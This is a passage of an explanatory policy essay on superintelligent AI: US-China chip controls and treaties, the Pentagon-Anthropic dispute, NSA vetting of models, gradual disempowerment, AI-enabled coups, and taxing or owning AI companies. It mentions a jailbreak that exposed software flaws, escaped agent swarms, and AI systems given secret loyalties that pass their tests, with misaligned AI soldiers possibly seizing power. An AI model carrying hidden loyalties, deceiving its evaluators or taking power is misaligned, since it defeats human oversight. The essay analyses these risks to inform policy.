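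On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power to train models without owning or importing the chips.

Smuggling is another gap. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s and one developer had them in one place, it could do 10²⁷ operations in about seven months, though in practice many buyers share them. The range is too wide to show whether China got enough chips for a frontier training run or far too few, which suggests that verifying a treaty by counting chips would be difficult.

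Export controls on chips can help an agreement or hinder it. They slow China down, which gives American companies more room to be careful. They also give China a reason to build factories that no foreign supplier can monitor, and to suspect that an American offer of joint limits is another way to hold it back. Washington could instead offer better chips in exchange for inspections. The agreement would then give China something it wants, and the chips would go to places that inspectors could visit. But China might take the chips and later expel the inspectors.

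### Two nuclear agreements

Negotiators have faced this danger before, and some of their agreements have held. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, when each had more than 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and both met the limits on time in 2001. It expired on schedule in 2009.

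START I limited things that are hard to hide, such as missile silos, submarines and bombers. The treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so nobody had to search warehouses for loose ones. Each side monitored the other by satellite, inspected its bases and received data from its missile tests. A little cheating would also have been almost useless, because 50 extra missiles wouldn't win a nuclear war against a country with thousands of warheads.

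The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea failed. North Korea froze the reactors it could use to make plutonium and let international inspectors watch them. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and arranged for an international group to build two power reactors that were less suited to making bombs. The freeze held for eight years. In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

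North Korea's cheating was only one cause of the deal's collapse. The oil often came late and the new reactors were years behind schedule, so North Korea could argue that the United States hadn't kept its side. But North Korea had also worked on enrichment away from the reactors that inspectors were watching.

An AI agreement could borrow a lot from START I, because large data centres are at least as easy to spot as missile silos. But it could fail as the Agreed Framework did if it limited only the size of training runs, because a country could keep to the limit and still improve its models through reinforcement learning or better algorithms. The most worrying difference from START I is that a little cheating might be decisive. A secret lead of a few months in automated AI research could grow quickly, unlike a hidden stock of missiles.

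Even a good treaty works only while the governments that joined it still want it. Russia suspended its participation in a later treaty, New START, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump usually describes AI as a race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News. Xi talks more about cooperation. At the White House on 24 September, he said that China and the United States had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete and should keep it under human control, as Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports.

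If we take their words literally, Trump is describing the first game and Xi the second. But either man could say this without meaning it, and the country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the one ahead to slow down. China is also trying hard to catch up. An offer from China to let inspectors into its data centres would be better evidence of Xi's intentions.

The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and agreed to a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that Washington can learn about China's advances and weaknesses from the talks. At the September summit in Washington, the two governments established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for telling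 each other about AI incidents.

The US and China agreed to a superintelligence dialogue and an incident channel, but they did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It also isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

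Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that China and the United States first define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a country that doesn't report one. A penalty for failing to report would make the channel much stronger, because a government may be most tempted to hide the incidents that reveal a new capability.

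The channel could be useful even though no limit exists and it couldn't show whether a country was keeping to one. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and began attacking Chinese networks, a quick warning might keep China from mistaking the accident for an attack by the US government. Over time, reports of close calls might also convince both governments that the danger is real, and the second game depends on that shared fear.

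### Has the dialogue met?

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides met in the United States shortly before the September summit for the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations.

It is less clear whether the round planned for November took place. Bessent said beforehand that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his speech). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Five days later, Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due that month in a Caixin opinion article about what the dialogue should cover next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced that the round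 took place. On the day Abiri's article appeared, Caixin reported that the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies under its export controls.

The Shenzhen meeting produced one new understanding. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. It also places no limit on how powerful AI can become.

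### A global pact

Britain has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Such a pact could make companies less likely to move to escape regulation, because they would have fewer places to go. Britain has brought the rivals together before. At its Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, though it didn't oblige them to act.

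The Trump administration opposes binding global rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports talks with China but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. A pact without the United States would leave out the country with the most advanced AI companies.

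Other countries have some leverage, however. The Netherlands controls the export of ASML's machines, Taiwan has TSMC's most advanced factories, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. Together they could make it expensive to build frontier AI outside a pact. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, so they are unlikely to use this leverage if the US government objects.

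A treaty between the United States and China would be simpler to negotiate than a global one, and would cover most of the developers that matter today. Other countries could join later, as they did with the ozone treaty, and the members could encourage them by refusing to sell chips to non-members.

### Can a leading country slow down alone?

If governments don't reach an agreement in time, a country could still restrain its own companies. Supporters argue that the leading country can give up some of its lead for safety and still stay ahead. Sam Altman made a moral version of this argument in September, writing that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness".

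Unless its rival slows down too, a country can't gain more time for safety work than the length of its lead, whether it slows its companies or pauses them completely. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. China would catch up after 12 months. In that time the Americans would make six months' worth of progress, so they would gain six extra months for safety work. A complete pause would also gain six months.

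The rival might slow down if it relies on copying. If half of China's progress came from imitating American models, China would fall to three-quarters of its normal speed when American companies halved theirs. China would then take 24 months to catch up, and the Americans would gain 12 months instead of six. But a stolen model wipes out the lead at once, so a country that wants to slow down safely has to protect its companies' secrets first.

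Opponents doubt that the lead is large enough, or that anyone can measure it. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in chips, but Epoch AI's 2025 estimate put open-weight models, many of them Chinese, only about three months behind the best closed ones. Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. A three-month lead would give much less time than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. To get that much time, the United States would need either a much larger lead or China's cooperation.

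The Cold War offers evidence for both sides. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests, and all three kept to it. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Instruments around the world could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but the biological weapons treaty had no inspections.

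Kennedy's approach would suit AI better than an open-ended pause. The United States could cap its companies' largest training runs for three months, invite inspectors to check, and extend the cap only if China did the same. If China refused, American companies would have lost at most three months. The offer would also test whether Xi means what he says about human control.

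## Would a government in control of superintelligence use it for the public?

A treaty binds companies through their governments, so it protects the public only if those governments want it to. Governments also want military power and economic growth, which depends on private investors. In the longer run, superintelligent AI could make a government less dependent on its citizens.

### Dependence on private investment

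Companies can influence a government without lobbying it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how in *The Market as Prison* (1982). If a new tax or rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less. People lose their jobs, tax revenue falls, and voters blame the government. Nobody has to make a threat, because each company is only protecting its own profits. Politicians expect this, so they avoid many reforms that voters would like.

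Governments and markets depend on each other. According to a review of Lindblom's earlier book, *Politics and Markets*, in The New York Review of Books, his rule is that markets exist only under the protection of political authority, and that every political authority uses markets.

Lindblom's theory seems to fit the AI boom. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the US economy in the first half of 2025, but 92% of its growth. The 92% figure overstates how much the country's growth depended on this investment, since other industries would have used some of the same money and electricity, and much of the equipment was imported. Even so, a president who fears a recession has a reason not to frighten AI investors.

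*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) is the standard formal reply. In its model, a government with the right taxes and transfers can achieve almost any division of consumption between workers and owners while private investment continues. It does this by taxing what owners take out of a company but not what they reinvest.

Suppose a company can pay its owners $100 now or invest the money and pay them $112 next year. A 40% tax on payouts reduces these amounts to $60 and $67.20. The owners still earn 12% by waiting, so they have the same reason to invest as before.

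The result fails if owners expect the tax to rise. If the rate is 20% this year and they expect 40% next year, they can have $80 now or $67.20 later, so they will take the money now. Przeworski and Wallerstein accept that investment can fall before a new tax takes effect.

This exception matters a lot for AI companies because most of their value is expected future profit. Talk of a heavy tax on superintelligence could reduce investment years before the tax began. The reply also works better for taxes than for safety rules. A rule that delayed the $112 by a year would cut the owners' annual return from 12% to about 6%, and no change to the tax on payouts would restore that return. A government could compensate the company in other ways, and Lindblom himself thought that assured profits could make strict rules acceptable to business. But the obvious way to assure an AI company's profits is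 a large government contract, which would give the state an interest in the company's success.

People who want slower AI development partly want investment to fall. But officials want the growth that investment brings, even if they don't always put it first. The communities that voted against data centres in November 2026 turned away investment and tax revenue. A data centre employs few people once it is running, so its owners can't threaten a town with mass unemployment as a carmaker could. Lindblom's theory therefore explains national politicians' caution about AI better than it explains local politics.

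### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also want AI for war and intelligence, and in 2026 this brought the US government into conflict with Anthropic. The company sold its Claude models for national security work, but its contracts prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts.

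On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes these dates from a court opinion. The label let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

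Two courts then reached opposite conclusions, under different laws. In August a judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing things the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

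In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling put companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

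The Pentagon has a reasonable democratic argument. Americans elected a president, not Amodei, to command the armed forces, and a supplier that can secretly change how a weapon behaves would have a lot of power over the state. But "any lawful use" lets the executive decide, at least at first, what is lawful. Congress also wrote most surveillance law before a machine could read and summarise everyone's messages.

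The dispute shows that the government can punish a large AI company but can't easily make it change its terms. The government may not need to if it can buy from a rival, so one company's refusal protects the public only if its capable rivals refuse too. In this case, OpenAI soon made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Anthropic lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million.

It is weaker evidence against Lindblom than it first appears. The government was willing to hurt one of the country's most valuable companies, but that company's American competitors could take the lost business, so total investment was unlikely to fall.

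### Two models switched off in an evening

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

The government didn't explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company says other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

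Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (Reuters, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It then lifted the controls, and customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

The US government can therefore take a frontier model away from its customers within hours, much faster than anything in the FRONTIER Act's ordinary timetable, although Congress has never passed a law to allow this. But export law is a poor substitute for a safety law. The order concerned foreigners' access, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently keep using the models, including to develop their successors.

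The secrecy is also a problem because outsiders can't easily tell a safety measure from a reprisal when officials don't have to give reasons. The June order may have prevented serious cyberattacks, or it may have been an overreaction to a trivial demonstration. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, though there is no public evidence that the order was a punishment.

### The discoveries in cryptography

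Security agencies' influence over AI companies became more visible in December. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers.

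The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithms or publish their methods. On 2 December the government had issued two warnings that were hard to reconcile. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026). In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

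Besides silence, the government may also have asked the companies to pause this line of research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private discussions had been going on since the summer and that the Trump administration asked for the pause, partly out of fear that China could steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes having asked for a pause, so it isn't clear what officials requested or who made the request.

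VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it. He thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the best models. If so, part of the US government knows more about frontier AI than its slow progress on legislation suggests.

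A secret regulator might still want the wrong thing. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit when a flaw goes unfixed. It reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company. Hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting it, and in 2017 other attackers used the tool in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England. In the 2026 case, the agencies warned the public and urged everyone to upgrade, which was probably in the public's interest, but voters would have had no way to know if the agencies had kept quiet.

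Security officials now have a leading role in overall AI policy. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his new AI task force. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The task force is also supposed to consult consumers and public interest groups. Intelligence officials are used to judging success by advantage over foreign rivals, though the task force's membership doesn't prove that military aims will take priority.

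### When a state no longer needs its people

Rulers have usually needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This gives people some power even where they can't vote, because they can strike, evade taxes or refuse to fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this power without any rebellion by machines or plot by humans.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to run them. When a company replaces its staff with cheaper AI, its competitors have to do the same to keep up. The government then collects less tax from wages and more from the owners of AI, and it can use AI for its own administration and policing. The people in charge are only trying to keep up with their rivals at each step, but ordinary people lose influence over all of these institutions. The changes also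 reinforce each other, because companies with more of the wealth can do more to shape laws and opinions, and those laws can speed up the replacement of people.

More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so a government that neglects schools and hospitals will eventually have less productive workers and less money. If nearly all its revenue came from a few AI companies, it could neglect both and lose little money. The state's dependence on investors, which Lindblom described, would meanwhile be much greater.

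One objection is that people can keep power after they stop being useful to the economy. Pensioners don't work, but they vote in large numbers, and few politicians dare to cut their pensions. If everyone kept the vote, a population with good incomes and no jobs might be just as hard to ignore. This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. They also live in countries where the army and police still consist of people, which makes it riskier for a government to ignore an election. Without that risk, votes would give people much less power.

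People could also use AI to defend their influence. An AI system that really served its user might read every draft law and warn the user about any clause that would reduce that influence. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that knowing about a problem is not enough if each person, company and country loses by being the first to resist it.

A further criticism, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose control. This assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could cause strikes, riots or a change of government, any of which could stop the construction of data centres. Disempowerment would then be less smooth than the theory suggests, and people would have more chances to prevent it, but they would need to act while chip factories and power stations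 still depended on human workers.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their people much. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and several other differences. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Oil wealth may also fail to produce the educated, specialised workforce that tends to demand a say in government.

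Other researchers doubt that oil is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some since 1800, and reported in 2011 that a rise in resource income did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil from foreign companies. Before that, much of the profit had gone abroad. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the income from AI goes straight to the government, as it would under nationalisation.

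Norway already had free elections, independent courts and an honest civil service when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one of the world's most democratic countries. In general, oil seems to help dictators stay in power more than it turns established democracies into dictatorships. This is fairly encouraging for democracies that get superintelligence, but discouraging for people who live under dictators.

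The comparison breaks down because oil replaces only a ruler's need for taxes. Superintelligence could replace much more.

| What a ruler needs | Oil state | State with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Oil sales | Income from AI |
| Skilled work | Engineers, often foreign | Mostly AI |
| Force | Soldiers and police, who can refuse orders | Possibly AI weapons and surveillance |
| Foreign trade | Customers for the oil | Chips and machinery, unless it can make its own |

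The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue in 1978, but strikes by oil workers cut off much of it, and his army declared itself neutral in February 1979. A ruler whose workers and soldiers were machines would face neither problem. Oil states may therefore give too optimistic a picture of a country where AI does nearly all the work.

An oil field produces something to sell, whereas a superintelligent system could make food, medicine and housing very cheap for a ruler to provide to citizens. People might then live well under a government they couldn't remove, but only as long as it chose to be generous.

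### Coups with AI

A ruler or company executive could also take power suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

Coup leaders normally need many people to cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI did the work of 90 of them, the chance that the other ten all cooperate would be about 60%.

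Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him or her.
- Someone at an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty, and the systems pass their tests and enter military service.
- A few people get exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

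The arithmetic is too simple, because people don't decide independently. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. So a general who seems certain to succeed may get everyone's cooperation without AI, while early signs of resistance can make a plot collapse. AI could still help a plotter by taking over the jobs of people who might start that resistance.

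Critics can also point out that if several companies and agencies had equally good AI, some of them would probably detect a plot and help stop it. This protection is strong while the leading companies have similarly capable systems, as they do now. It would be much weaker if one project used AI to speed up its research and got far ahead of the others. Merging the leading projects would help slow a race, but it would also make a coup easier by removing rivals that could detect it.

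Another objection is that the plotter's AI might not obey. Someone who seized a country with AI soldiers would have to trust them completely, and misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. This risk should worry plotters, and it makes a lasting human dictatorship less likely, but it doesn't help the public, who would lose control in either case.

Davidson and his co-authors want companies to make their systems refuse to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, and share their best capabilities with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The burden of these proposals would be small compared with the harm they might prevent. But a military that won't let a supplier restrict how it uses AI may also resist built-in refusals. The Pentagon's wording doesn't rule out refusals to help with a coup, because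 a coup is not a lawful use. Someone would still have to decide what an AI soldier does when a president and a court disagree about the law.

### Elections, courts and the press

In a democracy, voters can remove a government that wants the wrong thing, courts can overrule it, and journalists can reveal what it is doing. All three have already affected American AI policy, with mixed results.

Elections are powerful but infrequent. After the midterms of November 2026, Americans have no regular federal election until November 2028. If a president gained a decisive AI advantage in 2027 through lifted restrictions or secret programmes, voters would have no chance to respond first. On Erdil's slower forecast, they would have several presidential elections in which to respond.

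Courts can block government measures quickly, but they can also rule after the measures have been carried out. Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, and the judge blocked most of the government's measures before the end of the month. In the Washington case, the Pentagon's 180 days for removing Claude ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. If the full court now decides for Anthropic, the Pentagon will already have stopped using the company's products. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security, and governments are likely to describe superintelligence as a national security matter.

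Journalists revealed the NSA's vetting of unreleased models and the text of Anthropic's draft bill with help from people inside the government and the industry who were willing to talk. A government that replaced its officials with AI would have fewer people who could leak, so the free press, like resistance to a coup, depends on human officials.

### Has public opinion changed policy?

Most Americans want rules for AI. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred speed. In a Pew Research Center survey published that April, 58% worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. These figures are over a year old, but the data centre votes of November 2026 suggest that people had not become friendlier to the industry since.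 Many of those voters, however, may have cared more about electricity bills than about superintelligence.

Popularity often isn't enough to pass a law. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. Changes with about 80% public support happened only 43% of the time. They concluded that rich people and business groups had much more influence than average citizens. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. Both sides can accept that policy is hard to change, even when most people want to change it.

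The record on AI fits this pattern. Public opposition probably helped to defeat the ten-year ban on state AI laws, but governors and state attorneys general from both parties had also objected. Trump's executive order then pursued much the same aim without a vote in Congress. Public pressure may also have encouraged the White House accord, but the companies were asking for limits too. Public opinion has had its clearest effect on data centres, which people could vote on directly.

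So far, the public has been better at blocking things than at getting new laws passed. This helps against a ban on state laws or an unpopular data centre, though developers can move a rejected data centre to another county. It helps much less against a dangerous AI system, because a company can build one without asking voters unless a law already requires permission.

Public opinion has even less influence over the military and intelligence uses of AI, since people can't object to a programme they haven't heard of. Congress could reduce this problem without revealing technical secrets by requiring the executive to tell the intelligence committees whenever an agency blocks, delays or takes over a model, and to publish the number of such cases each year. Congress already requires the government to publish similar yearly figures on some kinds of national security surveillance.

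## Would taxes, public ownership or a ban do better than safety rules?

Safety rules leave private companies free to build superintelligent AI and keep most of the profit. A government could go further by taxing the companies, owning them, or banning superintelligence. Each would fix something that safety rules don't, but all three still need officials who understand AI and want to protect the public.

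| Intervention | What it removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public funds | The concentration of gains among a few owners | The race between companies, and the danger of misalignment | Public budgets that depend on AI profits |
| Public ownership | Pressure from private shareholders | Rivalry between states, and the danger of misalignment | A government that has to police itself |
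| Ban | The need to judge whether a superintelligent system is safe | Secret and foreign projects | Lost benefits, and a line that is hard to define |

### Taxing the gains

A windfall tax takes part of any profit that is far above normal. In 1997, the British government raised £5.2 billion with a one-off tax on utilities that earlier governments had sold too cheaply. Such a tax does little to discourage investment if investors didn't expect it and don't expect another. Enormous AI profits would not be a surprise, so *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes settling the terms early. Companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output, which is a little over $1 trillion a year.

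A government can also take shares in the companies (a public equity stake) and collect dividends like any other owner. It can put the shares or the tax revenue into a national fund. Norway's oil fund helps pay for the government's budget, while Alaska's sends residents a yearly payment, which has ranged from $992 to $3,284 since 2020.

The next table shows how much each person would get if the public's share of AI profits were split equally. If the companies made $2 trillion a year and the public got half, that $1 trillion would come to $2,941 a year for each of 340 million Americans, or $122 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people.

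| Yearly AI profits | Public share | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 20% | $118 | $5 |
| $2 trillion | 20% | $1,176 | $49 |
| $2 trillion | 50% | $2,941 | $122 |
| $20 trillion | 50% | $29,412 | $1,220 |

Only the amount in the last row, about $118,000 a year for a family of four, would come close to replacing Americans' wages. AI profits in that row would equal about a sixth of everything the world produces today.

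Companies can avoid a tax on profits by shifting them to another country on paper. Suppose a company makes $10 billion in a country with a 50% tax. It transfers ownership of its AI model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax, then pays the subsidiary $8 billion a year to use the model. It now owes $1 billion at home and $0.4 billion abroad, instead of $5 billion. The paper *The Missing Profits of Nations* estimates that multinationals move 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens. AI companies could probably do this more easily than most, because their most valuable asset is a file. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% in 2021, but a deal in January 2026 exempted American multinationals from much of it.

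People outside the taxing country may get nothing. If AI replaced a call-centre worker in Manila, the profit would go to an American company and the tax to the US government, whose citizens are about 4% of humanity. The Philippines could tax the company's sales to Filipinos, since a company can't move its customers to a tax haven nearly as easily as its patents. But a small country may not be able to resist American pressure. Even Canada dropped a 3% tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

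Taxes on profits also don't make companies more careful. For the $1.4 trillion company in the earlier example, a 50% tax would halve both the $50 billion cost of a delay and the $7 billion benefit, so the company would still release its system on time.

### Half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026 to give the public half ownership of the largest American AI companies. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock, payable in shares, according to Thomson Reuters. Because the tax would be on stock rather than profits, profit shifting would be much less useful for avoiding it. The tax would apply to companies with $200 million in annual AI sales, and those with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would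 Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. He expects it to generate hundreds of billions of dollars a year for direct payments, health care, education and housing, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*. The Center Square reports that the payments could be more than $1,000 a year for every American.

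Paying each person $1,000 a year would take $340 billion, or about 4.9% of the fund. But large American companies have recently paid only a little over 1% of their value in dividends each year. At 1.2%, the fund would receive $84 billion a year, enough for about $250 per person with nothing left for health care or housing. To pay $1,000, it would have to sell shares or persuade the companies to pay out more.

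The shares would matter more for safety than the payments would. A seven-member commission would hold the fund's voting shares, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). Sanders argues in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". A fund that owned half of every leading company would earn roughly the same whichever one won the race, so it would have little reason to hurry any of them. Its commissioners could also press all the companies to slow down together. In the race model, this common ownership would lower the enmity between companies and therefore the risk of disaster.

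But the public would also lose money whenever AI companies did badly. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. If a long safety pause halved their value, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion, and voters might blame the commissioners. Alaska's experience suggests that voters would notice the loss. In 2016 the state's governor cut the oil payment roughly in half to help with a budget deficit, and two years later Alaskans elected a successor who had promised to restore it.

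Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. A yearly payment may well make people more interested in how a fund is run, but they will probably watch the size of the payment more closely than the models' safety.

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad. Existing companies would find it hard to escape a one-time tax on shares they have already issued, but founders could more easily start new companies in another country, especially if they expected Congress to repeat the tax.

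### Should the state own AI outright?

Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wants to go further than Sanders. In his 2018 essay *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, he argues that private AI will put most people out of work and pass the wealth to a few owners, who will live off their intellectual property. He calls the result "a dictatorship of AI oligarchs". He says companies won't prevent it because they answer to shareholders. The state will therefore have to support the unemployed and, eventually, own the machines that replaced them. Feng adds that AI could process enough information to make a planned economy work. He also compares advanced AI to nuclear and biological weapons, which he thinks only a strong and stable state can keep safe.

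Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher, and Sean Welsh, who writes on robot ethics, reply in the Quillette article *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* that Feng offers a false choice between oligarchs and a one-party state. They dislike AI oligarchs too, but think elected governments can control them with antitrust law, safety standards and taxes. They point out that the British government spent less than a tenth of national income in the 19th century and now spends about a third, so the unregulated capitalism Feng describes no longer exists. They also argue that competition corrects mistakes because customers can abandon a bad product and voters can reject a bad policy, while a state monopoly removes both checks.

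Some of this reply is out of date. Bennett and Welsh thought AI was too brittle to handle anything new, which is no longer true of the best models. Their examples of targeted regulation have had mixed results. The EU did regulate AI, but the Australian draft law they mention, which would have exposed anonymous internet trolls to defamation suits, lapsed in 2022.

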